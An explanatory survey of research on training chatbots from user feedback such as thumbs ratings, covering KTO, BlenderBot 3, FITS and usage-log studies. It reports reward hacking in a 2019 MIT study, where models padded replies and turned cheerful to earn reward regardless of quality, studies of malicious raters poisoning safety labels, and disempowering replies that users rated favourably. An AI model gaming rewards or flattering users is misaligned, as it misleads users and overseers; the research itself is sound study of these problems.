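Developers now often choose KTO when their data are naturally unpaired. *ToolRec* (2026) uses it for an assistant that suggests queries on a phone or similar device, because KTO does not require two suggestions for the same situation. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to models that do not generate text one token after another. Automatic judges preferred the trained model's responses 65.9% of the time on one test set and 62.3% on another.

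Unpaired labels are also useful for long tasks. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 9 and 27 billion parameters to answer hard questions by searching the web. They labelled whole searches as desirable or undesirable by checking for wrong answers, unsupported conclusions, broken tool calls and needless searching. KTO produced a better model than DPO from the same pool of searches, so they used KTO before the final stage of reinforcement learning. They caution that the result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because DPO received the searches as pairs. The labels also came from automated checks, which are far more consistent than users.

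Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the labels are already binary, especially when one label is much more common than the other. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better if the preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better otherwise. BCO's prompt weights are worth adding when good and bad ratings come from different topics. DRO suits numerical ratings if each prompt has several responses.

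A separate reward model still has advantages for thumbs data. Developers can check whether its scores depend on a response's topic rather than its quality before any chatbot learns from them. They can also combine the model with other signals and use it to score new responses. The unpaired methods learn only from responses that already have labels, and the chatbot learns any flaws in those labels directly.

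## Research chatbots opened to crowdworkers and the public

Researchers paid for, simulated or borrowed nearly all the labels in the experiments described so far. Between 2019 and 2023, teams at Facebook (now Meta) and MIT instead collected judgements of single replies from people as they chatted with the teams' systems, first crowdworkers and later members of the public. Facebook's teams also released their data, which became the first open record of such feedback in open-domain dialogue (conversation on any subject). The chatbots were poor by the standards of 2026, so the quality of their replies matters less now than how people used the feedback buttons.

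### Noticing a mistake after making it

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, January 2019) introduced a "self-feeding" chatbot that gathered training data from its own conversations. It made small talk by choosing from about 128,000 sentences that people had written. A separate classifier used the conversation, including the user's latest message, to predict whether the user was satisfied. If the predicted satisfaction fell below 0.5, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said. Otherwise it carried on, and the team later trained it to imitate the user's message. Imitating users works for small talk, where both sides have the same role, but not for an assistant, whose users mostly give instructions.

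To train the classifier, crowdworkers rated each reply from 1 to 5 as they chatted. The team counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3, 4 or 5 as satisfied, and dropped the 2s to separate the two classes more clearly. Trained on only 1,000 ratings, the classifier caught 84% of the unsatisfactory replies, and 84% of those it flagged were unsatisfactory. The obvious alternative, asking for help whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say, was no better than always asking, because at its best setting it flagged practically every reply. Most remarks in small talk have many good answers, so being unsure which one to pick doesn't mean the reply will be bad.

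Just over half of the workers' suggestions could serve as replies word for word. The rest described a good reply or listed several. The team trained the chatbot to predict these suggestions as an extra task, then tested how often it could pick a person's real reply out of 20 candidates. Adding 60,000 suggestions and 60,000 saved user messages to 20,000 examples of human conversation raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000 examples of human conversation, the gain was only 1.6 points.

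Good replies were much harder to detect than bad ones. A classifier trained on more than 34,000 examples to recognise replies rated 5 never got above 70% precision, even when it had to find only a tenth of them. Hancock and colleagues explain that complaints resemble one another, while pleased users just continue the conversation. When the team trained the chatbot on its own replies that had passed the satisfaction classifier, its accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. The
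 chatbot's mistakes were also unusually blatant. When asked whether it preferred the beach or the woods for a picnic, it replied that it was seeing a doctor about its knees. Users today may not complain about a fluent but wrong answer because they may not notice the error.

### Votes against conversational cues

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared explicit votes with implicit feedback in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (July 2019). Their website let people talk to more than 40 chatbots and vote single messages up or down. From 14,232 exchanges, the team computed several rewards, including the votes, the sentiment of the user's messages, the number of words the user typed, and laughter, measured by counting "ha". They then trained a chatbot on each reward separately.

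The model was trained offline, on a fixed set of past conversations, so it could not try out new replies. Offline learning tends to overestimate the quality of replies that the data do not cover, because there is no evidence to correct the estimate. The team countered this with a KL penalty. Crowdworkers then talked to the trained chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35.

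| Reward used in training | Quality | Total of five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment from the user | 2.47 | 15.40 |
| Chatbot asks questions | 2.29 | 14.71 |
| Words the user typed | 2.11 | 13.70 |
| Change from negative to positive sentiment | 2.02 | 13.60 |
| Length of the conversation | 2.20 | 13.57 |
| Votes | 2.14 | 13.00 |
| Laughter | 1.96 | 12.98 |
| Similarity between user's and chatbot's messages | 1.93 | 12.43 |

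The reward based on sentiment did best, and the one based on votes came sixth. Jaques and colleagues attribute the result for votes to their scarcity, because testers seldom used the buttons even though they were instructed to. They conclude that implicit cues are the more scalable signal, and they developed the approach further in 2020. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Sentiment's lead over votes is about as large as its margin of error, and the second-best reward isn't based on users' reactions. The models trained on a mixture of the cues also drew more positive reactions than the original model, but their quality ratings were no better.

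Without the KL penalty, a model trained on the mixture asked a question in every turn and padded each reply to the 30-token limit with near-nonsense. With the penalty, the models wrote normal sentences but became more polite, supportive and cheerful. Both are examples of reward hacking, three years before ChatGPT, though the second is milder. It is also harder to object to because users did respond well to it, but the models could now earn reward with a cheerful tone whether or not the reply was any good.

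### Labels, comments and corrections compared

Votes might have failed at MIT because they were rare or because each vote contained so little information. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2023; first released in August 2022) removed the first problem by requiring feedback on every reply. Crowdworkers asked chatbots with web search to help with tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau, and marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, they described the problem in their own words and chose a cause: a bad search query, poor use of the search results, or something else. They then supplied a better query, passage or reply, and the chatbot continued from the corrected version so that one failure did not ruin the conversation. The dataset, FITS, contains more than 14,000 conversations.

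The team used the corrections for supervised fine-tuning. They trained a reward model, a pointwise classifier with 311 million parameters, on the binary labels. They then used it to choose which of several replies to show (rejection sampling) and which to fine-tune on (reward-based learning).

They also tried Director, a method from June 2022 that needs no separate reward model. Director adds a second output layer to the chatbot that estimates how likely each possible next token is to belong in a good reply. Suppose the chatbot would choose one word with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, and the second layer scores them 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.12 and 0.36, so after rescaling the second word has a probability of 0.75. Director steers the reply as it is being written, whereas rejection sampling can only help if one of the finished candidates is good. Its weakness is that each label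 covers a whole reply, so harmless words in a bad reply also count as bad examples.

Crowdworkers tested the methods on two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. They judged every reply and gave each conversation a final rating out of 5.

| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2: good replies | BlenderBot 2: rating | SeeKeR: good replies | SeeKeR: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
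| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Binary, reward-based learning | 36.4% | 2.83 | – | – |
| Binary, rejection sampling | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Binary, Director | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 3.22 | 51.3% | 3.55 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
| Corrected search steps | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Corrected search steps and binary, Director | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

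So binary labels help when there are enough of them. Xu and colleagues recommend Director, although it beat rejection sampling by less than two points and they tested significance only against the untrained chatbots. Corrections to the search steps helped more than any other single kind of feedback, which is unsurprising because they identify the faulty part and repair it.

Although more replies passed, the rating of the whole conversation fell slightly in four of the five tests with binary labels alone, and rose by only 0.03 in the fifth. Perhaps training on the labels helped the chatbots avoid clear failures without making them more useful for the task. A gain in approval per message does not guarantee that users will think better of the chatbot.

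Few real users would write corrections after every mistake, but some do complain. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, published a method in October 2022 for turning a bad reply plus a complaint into a good reply. To imitate a product, they kept the labels and corrections for only 20% of FITS replies and hid the others, but left all the written comments in place. Their system, Juicer, works in four steps:

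1. It trains a satisfaction classifier on the labels, and a "reply corrector" that takes a conversation, a bad reply and the user's comment and writes a better reply.
2. The classifier fills in the missing labels.
3. For each bad reply, the corrector writes 60 alternatives, and the classifier picks the best or rejects them all.
4. The chatbot trains on the good replies and the corrected ones.

A comment like "You are talking nonsense!" is of no use for this because it confirms only that the reply was bad, whereas a request to go back to talking about fruit also indicates what to write. The team therefore kept only comments that resembled the chatbot's next message, reasoning that the chatbot had been able to act on them. About 62% of cases passed this filter.

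Juicer raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies from 33.2% to 41.9%, and to 45.5% when combined with Director. Fine-tuning on the available human corrections alone gave 39.4%, and a version given all the hidden labels reached 47.0%. But the method relies on explanations of bad replies, which FITS workers had to give every time. When the classifier was given these explanations, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad replies) was about 95%. On replies from a public chatbot, whose users didn't have to explain anything, it was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real complaints may be too sparse for the method.

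### What the public's thumbs meant

Meta opened the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, about four months before ChatGPT's release. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, web search and long-term memory, on a website that looked like a messaging app. Users could give each of the chatbot's messages a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs down opened a menu with five reasons: off topic or ignoring me, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, looks like spam or ads, and other. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data.

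The fullest analysis is in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, June 2023), the paper on a successor called BlenderBot 3x. It covers 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. For each kind of reaction, three crowdworkers read a sample of the messages that received it and decided by majority whether each message was good. The table also includes figures from a small early test of the 175-billion-parameter model with visitors recruited through advertisements.

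| User's reaction | Early test | August to November 2022 | Good according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 4.0% | 2.3% | 89.7% |
| Down: off topic | 1.15% | 0.85% | 38.4% |
| Down: nonsensical or incorrect | 1.10% | 1.04% | 53.2% |
| Down: rude or inappropriate | 0.16% | 0.10% | 45.8% |
| Down: spam | 0.12% | – | – |
| Down: other | 0.46% | 0.21% | 70.5% |
| None | 93.0% | 95.5% | 82.5% |

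Among users, 31% pressed a thumb at least once, and 19% of conversations contain one. Thumbs up and thumbs down were about equally common, so the positivity rate was near 50%, although crowdworkers considered 83% of the chatbot's messages good. This is the distortion that arises when people are readier to rate what they dislike, and here the size of the effect can be worked out. Multiplying the number of messages in each group by the share that crowdworkers called good gives the chance of each reaction:

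| Crowdworkers' verdict | Chance of a thumbs up | Chance of a thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| Good message | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bad message | 1.1% | 5.8% |

A bad message was about twice as likely as a good one to get any rating. A thumbs down was more informative than a thumbs up, because it was nearly five times as likely on a bad message as on a good one, while a thumbs up was only twice as likely on a good message as on a bad one. The probability that a message was good was about 82% overall and only 90% given a thumbs up. This asymmetry between thumbs up and thumbs down matches the self-feeding chatbot's difficulty in recognising its own best replies. It also contradicts the assumption in some correction methods that every rating correctly reflects the message's quality and only the rating rates are unknown.

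Users gave good messages a thumbs down at a low rate, but good messages were so common that crowdworkers disagreed with about half of all thumbs down. The crowdworkers were not necessarily right, since only the user knew what the question meant. Agreement rates also depend heavily on how researchers count. In a separate test of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot, Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes, almost the reverse of the later pattern. The researchers counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which made agreement more likely for a thumbs down and less likely for a thumbs up.

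### Hostile users and malicious ratings

A public chatbot also attracts people who want to make it misbehave. Xu and colleagues called a BlenderBot 3 conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, though they acknowledge that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. About a quarter of conversations met this definition. Crowdworkers judged 46% of the users' messages good in these conversations, compared with 75% in the others.

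Hostile users' ratings were much better than their messages. These users gave both thumbs up and thumbs down less often than ordinary users. Crowdworkers considered 81% of the messages that hostile users liked to be good, compared with 92% in ordinary conversations, but part of that gap exists because the chatbot performed worse in hostile conversations. When users gave a thumbs down because a reply was "off topic" or "nonsensical", crowdworkers agreed with hostile users slightly more often than with ordinary ones.

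Visitors who came through the early advertisements were far less hostile than those who came after the launch. By then, news coverage had made the chatbot famous, and many conversations turned to divisive politics or to Meta and its chief executive. The sample of raters can therefore change within days even when the product stays the same.

A few malicious raters could do more harm than their share suggests if they rate a lot. In August 2022, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether a developer can detect them. They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe, assigned about ten messages to each simulated user, and made half the users malicious. The basic detection method trains a model on part of the data and uses it to check the labels in the rest. A developer can delete single labels that contradict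 the model, delete every label from users who contradict it too often, or do both. A softer version gives each label a trust score,

$$\text{trust} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\bar f,$$

where $f$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose and $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other labels. If the model is undecided about a message ($f = 0.5$) but the user's other labels look wrong ($\bar f = 0.2$), then with $\alpha = 0.5$ the trust is 0.35, and the label goes if the cut-off is higher than that.

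The table gives the error rate of the final safety classifier for three kinds of malicious user, and for a group without any.

| Labels removed before training | No malicious users | Flip 80% of labels | Mark everything safe | Send only disguised abuse, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| All labels from suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
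| Both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Labels with low trust | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| All malicious labels (ideal) | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that judging a user's whole record works better than judging single labels, though combining the two works best. When malicious users flipped 80% of their labels, deleting all of a user's labels did worse than deleting single labels, because it also discarded the 20% that were correct. In the last kind of attack, all these filters did more harm than good. The only examples of disguised abuse in the data were labeled "safe", so the model had no correctly labeled examples to compare them with. When suspicious labels were deleted one by one, 71% of the deleted labels were honest.

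The method has a drawback that barely appears in the simulation. It identifies malicious users by their disagreement with the majority, so it can't distinguish a user with unusual but sincere tastes from a malicious one. It also needs several ratings per person. On real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from BlenderBot 3 users, removing suspicious users improved the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. This modest gain fits the finding that most ratings from hostile conversations were sincere.

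### Paid labels and public thumbs as training data

Those accuracy figures come from the most direct comparison of paid and public single-message ratings. Xu and colleagues trained one 400-million-parameter pointwise classifier on each source and tested both on BlenderBot 3 messages whose ratings three crowdworkers had agreed on.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| About 79,000 public thumbs | 80.7% |
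| Public thumbs without suspicious users | 82.0% |
| About 19,000 messages labelled by crowdworkers | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered thumbs | 89.2% |

A model trained on fewer than 2,000 messages with paid labels reached 82.5%, more than a model trained on all the public thumbs ratings. Adding the thumbs ratings to this small set gained another 1.3 points, but adding them to the full set of paid labels gained almost nothing. The test is biased towards the paid labels, because it measures how well a model predicts crowdworkers' judgements, and usually three crowdworkers had judged each message. Testing against users' own opinions of the replies might have narrowed the gap. Still, a developer who wants to predict careful outside judgement would do better to buy a few thousand labels before collecting a hundred thousand thumbs ratings.

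The team then used reward models to label all of BlenderBot 3's public messages as good or bad, and trained a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot on the labeled messages with the binary Cringe loss. They measured how many words its replies shared with replies written by experts.

| Source of the good and bad labels | Overlap with experts' replies (F1) |
|---|---|
| No training on labels | 16.5 |
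| Public thumbs, used directly | 15.2 |
| Reward model trained on public thumbs | 16.8 |
| Reward model trained on paid labels, thumbs and safety data | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round on the new model's replies | 17.8 |

Using the thumbs directly made the chatbot worse on this measure, while using them to train a reward model first made it slightly better. The reward model averages out some of the noise and labels the 95% of messages that nobody rated. This is a practical reason to use a separate reward model rather than train directly on thumbs, although better direct methods such as KTO did not yet exist.

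A single good-or-bad score was too coarse for safety training. After training with the best reward model, the small chatbot replied safely in 59.8% of the most hostile conversations, down from 64.2%, even though the reward model had learned from safety data. The team suspects that other qualities outweighed safety in the score. They solved the problem with separate training examples of when to change the subject and when not to, after which over 99% of replies were safe.

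Two large laboratories had avoided this by asking crowdworkers narrower questions. For LaMDA, which Google described in early 2022, crowdworkers gave single replies separate yes-or-no labels for being sensible, specific, interesting and safe. Google trained classifiers on these labels, discarded candidate replies that scored as unsafe, and ranked the rest by quality. For Sparrow, which DeepMind described later that year, people tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, such as not claiming to have a body, and then reported whether it had. DeepMind trained a classifier on those reports and used it alongside reward models trained on pairwise comparisons. These labels are binary, like thumbs, but a "no" means that somebody read the reply and answered a specific question. In a public product, a missing thumb is hard to interpret, and a thumbs down can refer to the facts, the tone or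 the topic. BlenderBot 3's menu of reasons recovered some of this detail, but only from people who had already pressed the button.

For the full 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x, Meta repeated the training for three rounds. It also made the labels stricter and added hand-written rules against repetition and missing punctuation, which the reward model had failed to detect. In conversations with safe contexts, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new model's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The same kind of worker, following the same instructions, had labeled the paid training data, so the results from the public website, where both models ran, are stronger evidence. There, 3.5% of the new model's messages received a thumbs up, compared with 2.1% for BlenderBot 3, and 1.4% received a thumbs down, compared with 1.6%.

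The website figures cover only 957 conversations. If these were of normal length and split evenly between the models, each model produced about 5,000 messages. At that sample size, the rise in thumbs up is unlikely to be chance, but the fall in thumbs down is within the margin of error. Users complained more often than before about nonsense and repetition, and less often about off-topic replies. The improvement cannot be credited to public thumbs ratings alone, because the reward model had learned mostly from paid labels. Later in 2023, work on the Cringe loss replaced binary labels with preference pairs and got better results.

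## What usage logs show about who rates and what a rating means

Most people use an assistant for tasks like finding a recipe or fixing a bug, not to improve the product. Logs from deployed assistants record which rating buttons these people press, but researchers have to infer why. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down could reflect the quality of the reply, the user's experience of the whole conversation, or whether the reply agreed with the user.

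### How few people rate

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks in which 372 people used Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs buttons for every reply. They rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%, in 2% of conversations. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions from a popular Chinese assistant and found 65 dislikes, or 0.16%. The sampled users had volunteered to share their logs, so they may have been more willing than most to give feedback. The public rated BlenderBot 3 more often, pressing a thumb on about 4.5% of its messages.

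Asking users for a rating helps to get one. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, studied 12 months of conversations with TWIZ-v2, a cooking and do-it-yourself assistant open to all Alexa users in the United States. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end, and users rated over 5,000 of the 30,000 conversations studied (16.7%). But the researchers had excluded very short conversations, and people who left midway may never have been asked. The ratings clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that people with strong opinions were more likely to answer.

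How often users leave ratings also varies by subject. Morandi and Viswanathan cite gaps of 10 to 1 and even 30 to 1 between topics in commercial products. *Working with AI* (2025), which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Microsoft's Copilot to see where AI helps most at work, warns that people who do some kinds of task may be more critical. It therefore also used a language model to judge whether Copilot had completed each task.

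A large product can still collect many ratings. Hong and colleagues trained a model on 8,559 disliked replies and about as many liked ones. At one dislike per 615 sessions, collecting that many dislikes would take about 5.3 million sessions.

### Dissatisfaction without a thumbs down

To find unhappy users who never press the dislike button, Hong and colleagues examined the turns around explicit dislikes, where users had confirmed they were dissatisfied. They wrote rules based on the behaviour they saw there, applied them to all the sessions, and had a language model check the matches.

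| Signal | Rule | Count in 40,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | Wording very close to the previous question | 10,337 |
| Rephrased question | Wording close to the previous question | 4,773 |
| Skimming | New message soon after the reply | 756 |
| Complaint | Set phrases | 199 |
| Dismissal | Set phrases | 187 |
| Dislike | Button | 65 |

The rule for skimming uses the time $\Delta$ in seconds between a reply and the user's next message, and the reply's length $\ell$ in characters:

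$$\frac{\Delta}{\ell} < 0.15 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta < 30.$$

The team chose these limits by looking at skims that came before a dislike. For replies longer than 200 characters, the first condition makes no difference, because $0.15 \times 200 = 30$. Disliked replies in the benchmark average 836 characters, so a typical one counts as skimmed whenever the user wrote back within half a minute.

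The logs contained 159 repeated questions for every dislike, but some of those repeats may not have been signs of failure. Someone who asks for a joke twice may have enjoyed the first one. The method starts from dislikes, so it shows how dissatisfied users behave but not how often satisfied users do the same things. A developer needs both figures to interpret a repeat. People who press dislike may also behave differently from the many who never rate anything.

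Complaints are clearer than dislikes and were three times as common, but they often come too late for the product to recover. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, over 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded badly to the complaint.

### What people dislike

Hong and colleagues built part of their benchmark from 1,000 disliked and 1,000 liked replies, recorded between January and March 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.7 describe what was good or bad about each one, then grouped the descriptions. The most common fault in disliked replies was verbosity or repetition (34%), followed by an incomplete task (25%), misunderstanding what the user wanted (12%) and factual errors (11%). The most common strengths of liked replies were accuracy, depth and detail.

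A language model inferred these reasons, and the team had kept only cases where the feedback seemed credible and representative. The figure for factual errors is also probably too low, because users can't dislike an error they haven't noticed. Even so, a thumbs down on this product often seems to mean the reply was tiresome to read. By contrast, crowdworkers in the BlenderBot experiment who saw two chatbots side by side mostly chose the longer replies. People who have to read a long reply to get something done may feel differently about length.

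Standard quality rubrics miss many of the replies that users dislike. Three leading models identified only 20% to 42% of the disliked replies when scoring with rubrics from other benchmarks, including HelpSteer2, but 56% to 65% when asked whether the user would be satisfied.

### Outsiders often disagree with users

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether other people could tell how a user had rated a conversation. They took 100 of the TWIZ-v2 conversations, 20 at each rating from 1 to 5, and had three annotators read the transcripts and rate them from the user's point of view. They then counted 1 and 2 as negative and 3 to 5 as positive, and measured agreement with kappa:

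$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The annotators agreed with each other on 80% of cases. The published figures imply that chance would give about 51%, so kappa is $(0.80-0.51)/(1-0.51) = 0.59$. The annotators agreed with the users on 61% of cases, against about 50% by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.22.

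Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gap to stricter annotators, but the annotators were only about 0.3 points stricter than users on the 100 sampled conversations. Their average rating was 2.7, and the sample was chosen so that the users' average was 3.0. The paper instead compares 2.7 with 3.4, the users' average for all rated conversations. Strictness also doesn't change the order in which people rank conversations, yet the rank correlation was 0.70 between annotators and only 0.24 between annotators and users.

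One possible explanation for the gap is that users' ratings are noisy. A user may be in a hurry, press the wrong number or be annoyed about something else. But noise alone could explain the gap only if there were a great deal of it. If users and annotators were judging the same thing with independent errors, the standard correction for unreliable measurements implies that only about $0.24^2/0.70 = 8\%$ of the variation in users' ratings reflected what they were judging, and the rest was noise.

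The other explanation is that users know things that the transcript leaves out, such as how dinner turned out or how long they waited for an answer. Annotators would then agree closely because they all lacked the same information. The logs give this some support. Users who did not start a task gave an average rating of 3.05, compared with 3.84 for those who started one and 4.17 for those who finished one. But of the 39 features the researchers tested, even the best predictor, progress through the task, had a correlation of only 0.26 with the rating. Probably both explanations are partly right. Having the same users rate the same conversations twice would help separate them by showing how much ratings vary at random.

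UXBench found a similar disagreement over single replies. Three people with call-centre experience each tried to tell liked replies from disliked ones in 50 cases, half of each kind. They were right 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models did about as well overall but were too lenient. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of liked replies and 62% of disliked ones.

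Hong and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings, using a pointwise classifier built on Tencent's Hunyuan 3. It predicted 77.2% of ratings correctly, compared with 64.3% for a preview version of Hunyuan 3 without this training. The ratings therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn. Part of the improvement came from adjusting to how critical users are, because the trained model recognised 72% of disliked replies, up from 33%, but only 82% of liked ones, down from 96%. It was only two percentage points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.7, which had no such training.

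Information about the user also seems to help. Five language models improved by an average of 4.5 points when told to infer the user's knowledge, goal and mood before judging the reply. This fits the idea that outsiders miss part of what the user experienced.

### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

A rating can faithfully record what a user felt and still be a poor guide to what is good for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could

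- distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that the neighbours are spying on them;
- replace the user's own value judgements, for example by declaring a partner toxic;
- take over decisions that depend on the user's values, for example by writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

In 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from December 2025, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. To study ratings, the team used a separate set of 563,612 conversations in which users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. In a test, over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human labels, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

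The positivity rate rose over the period:

| Month | Thumbs up | Month | Thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | 75.7% | May 2025 | 81.5% |
| Nov 2024 | 73.4% | Jun 2025 | 82.3% |
| Dec 2024 | 72.8% | Jul 2025 | 83.7% |
| Jan 2025 | 77.1% | Aug 2025 | 83.5% |
| Feb 2025 | 79.4% | Sep 2025 | 81.2% |
| Mar 2025 | 80.8% | Oct 2025 | 83.7% |
| Apr 2025 | 81.7% | Nov 2025 (part) | 83.6% |

The team drew about 42,857 conversations from every full month, so the data cannot show whether people rated more or less often over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn that people who rate are a self-selected group and may be more likely to rate replies that were especially good or bad, so an 80% positive rating rate does not mean that 80% of all replies were good.

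Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds had a higher positivity rate than average. The same pattern held within each subject area, so it isn't just that people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about debugging code. But the people in these conversations may be more generous raters in general, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

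The result is also harder to interpret because users give a thumbs up or down to one message, while the classifier graded the whole conversation up to that point. A user may have liked a helpful last reply in a conversation that had gone wrong much earlier.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. Ratings were still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or taken on someone else's judgements. Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A conversation generally counted as harm to a user's actions only if it contained regret or resentment about the assistant's influence, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs down. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users.

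The split still shows that a thumbs down can record a harm only if the user has noticed it by the time of rating. Someone who feels enlightened by a false belief will press thumbs up, and someone who regrets a message a week later may never change the rating.

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, though moderate and severe cases stayed below 10%. The cause is unclear. Sharma, McCain and colleagues consider the possibility that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users submit fewer complaints about mistakes and other conversations make up a larger share of those rated. If so, the mix of conversations in a thumbs dataset could change even if the users stayed the same.

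### Whether a reward model learns the same preference

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained on preferences, in this case to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose the best.

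Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. The preference model therefore did not favor such replies as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, but it did not reliably select against them either. The test does not show what a reward model trained only on thumbs ratings would prefer.

Some of the replies labelled disempowering were also fairly harmless. In one example, a tired user who had not eaten asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The preference model gave a score of 0.84 to a reply that told the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. It gave −0.14 to a reply with much the same advice that ended by handing the decision back to the user. Many people would probably prefer the first reply too. The grader also sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference.

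### Why people don't rate, or rate badly

Logs can't explain silence, so Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven worked at technology companies or universities and used chatbots for complex tasks, while five had little experience of such use. The researchers identified four barriers, each with a part played by the assistant and a part played by the user:

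| Barrier | What the assistant does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Starts again or gives up |
| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skips the checking |
| Communication | Apologises without asking what is wrong | Cannot put the problem into words |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or changes too much | Writes something like "try again" |

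After a bad answer, people often began by repeating or rephrasing the request, which one participant put down to "sheer laziness". When a conversation went off course, people most often ended it instead of correcting the assistant. They started a new chat, switched to another model or finished the work themselves. Several of the inexperienced users did not know they could give feedback.

The interviews dealt mainly with corrections typed into the chat, so they better explain why users don't type complaints than why they don't click a thumbs rating. The verifiability barrier applies to both. One participant described checking answers by gut feeling, and so could rate only how plausible the answers seemed. Another sometimes held back feedback because they were still learning from the answer. People in that position may give a thumbs up to an answer that sounds confident but is wrong.

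The study can suggest reasons, but it had too few participants to show how common they are. In a follow-up experiment, 20 people did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a version that let them comment on particular passages and prompted them to clarify vague feedback. They gave more and better feedback with the second system. But the researchers had chosen tasks that required feedback, and participants had to spend at least 20 minutes on each, whereas real users can leave whenever they like.

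Users also gain little from giving a thumbs up or down, since it doesn't help them finish their task. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to explain what happens after someone submits feedback. Otherwise, people may skip the question or, if they can't, give a meaningless answer.

### What companies do with rated conversations

Rating a message can let a company train on the whole conversation, which may put some people off rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives a similar rule for personal accounts, under which a rating lets the company store the whole conversation for up to five years and use it for research and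 training. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* gives a normal retention period of 30 days for users who decline training.

Business accounts have more protection. Anthropic does not train on their conversations by default, but it may when someone rates a reply. The owner of a team account can switch rating off. Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, which covers Gemini Notebook, says that Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years and uses feedback data to develop machine learning. Human reviewers can see the feedback unless it comes from a Workspace account.

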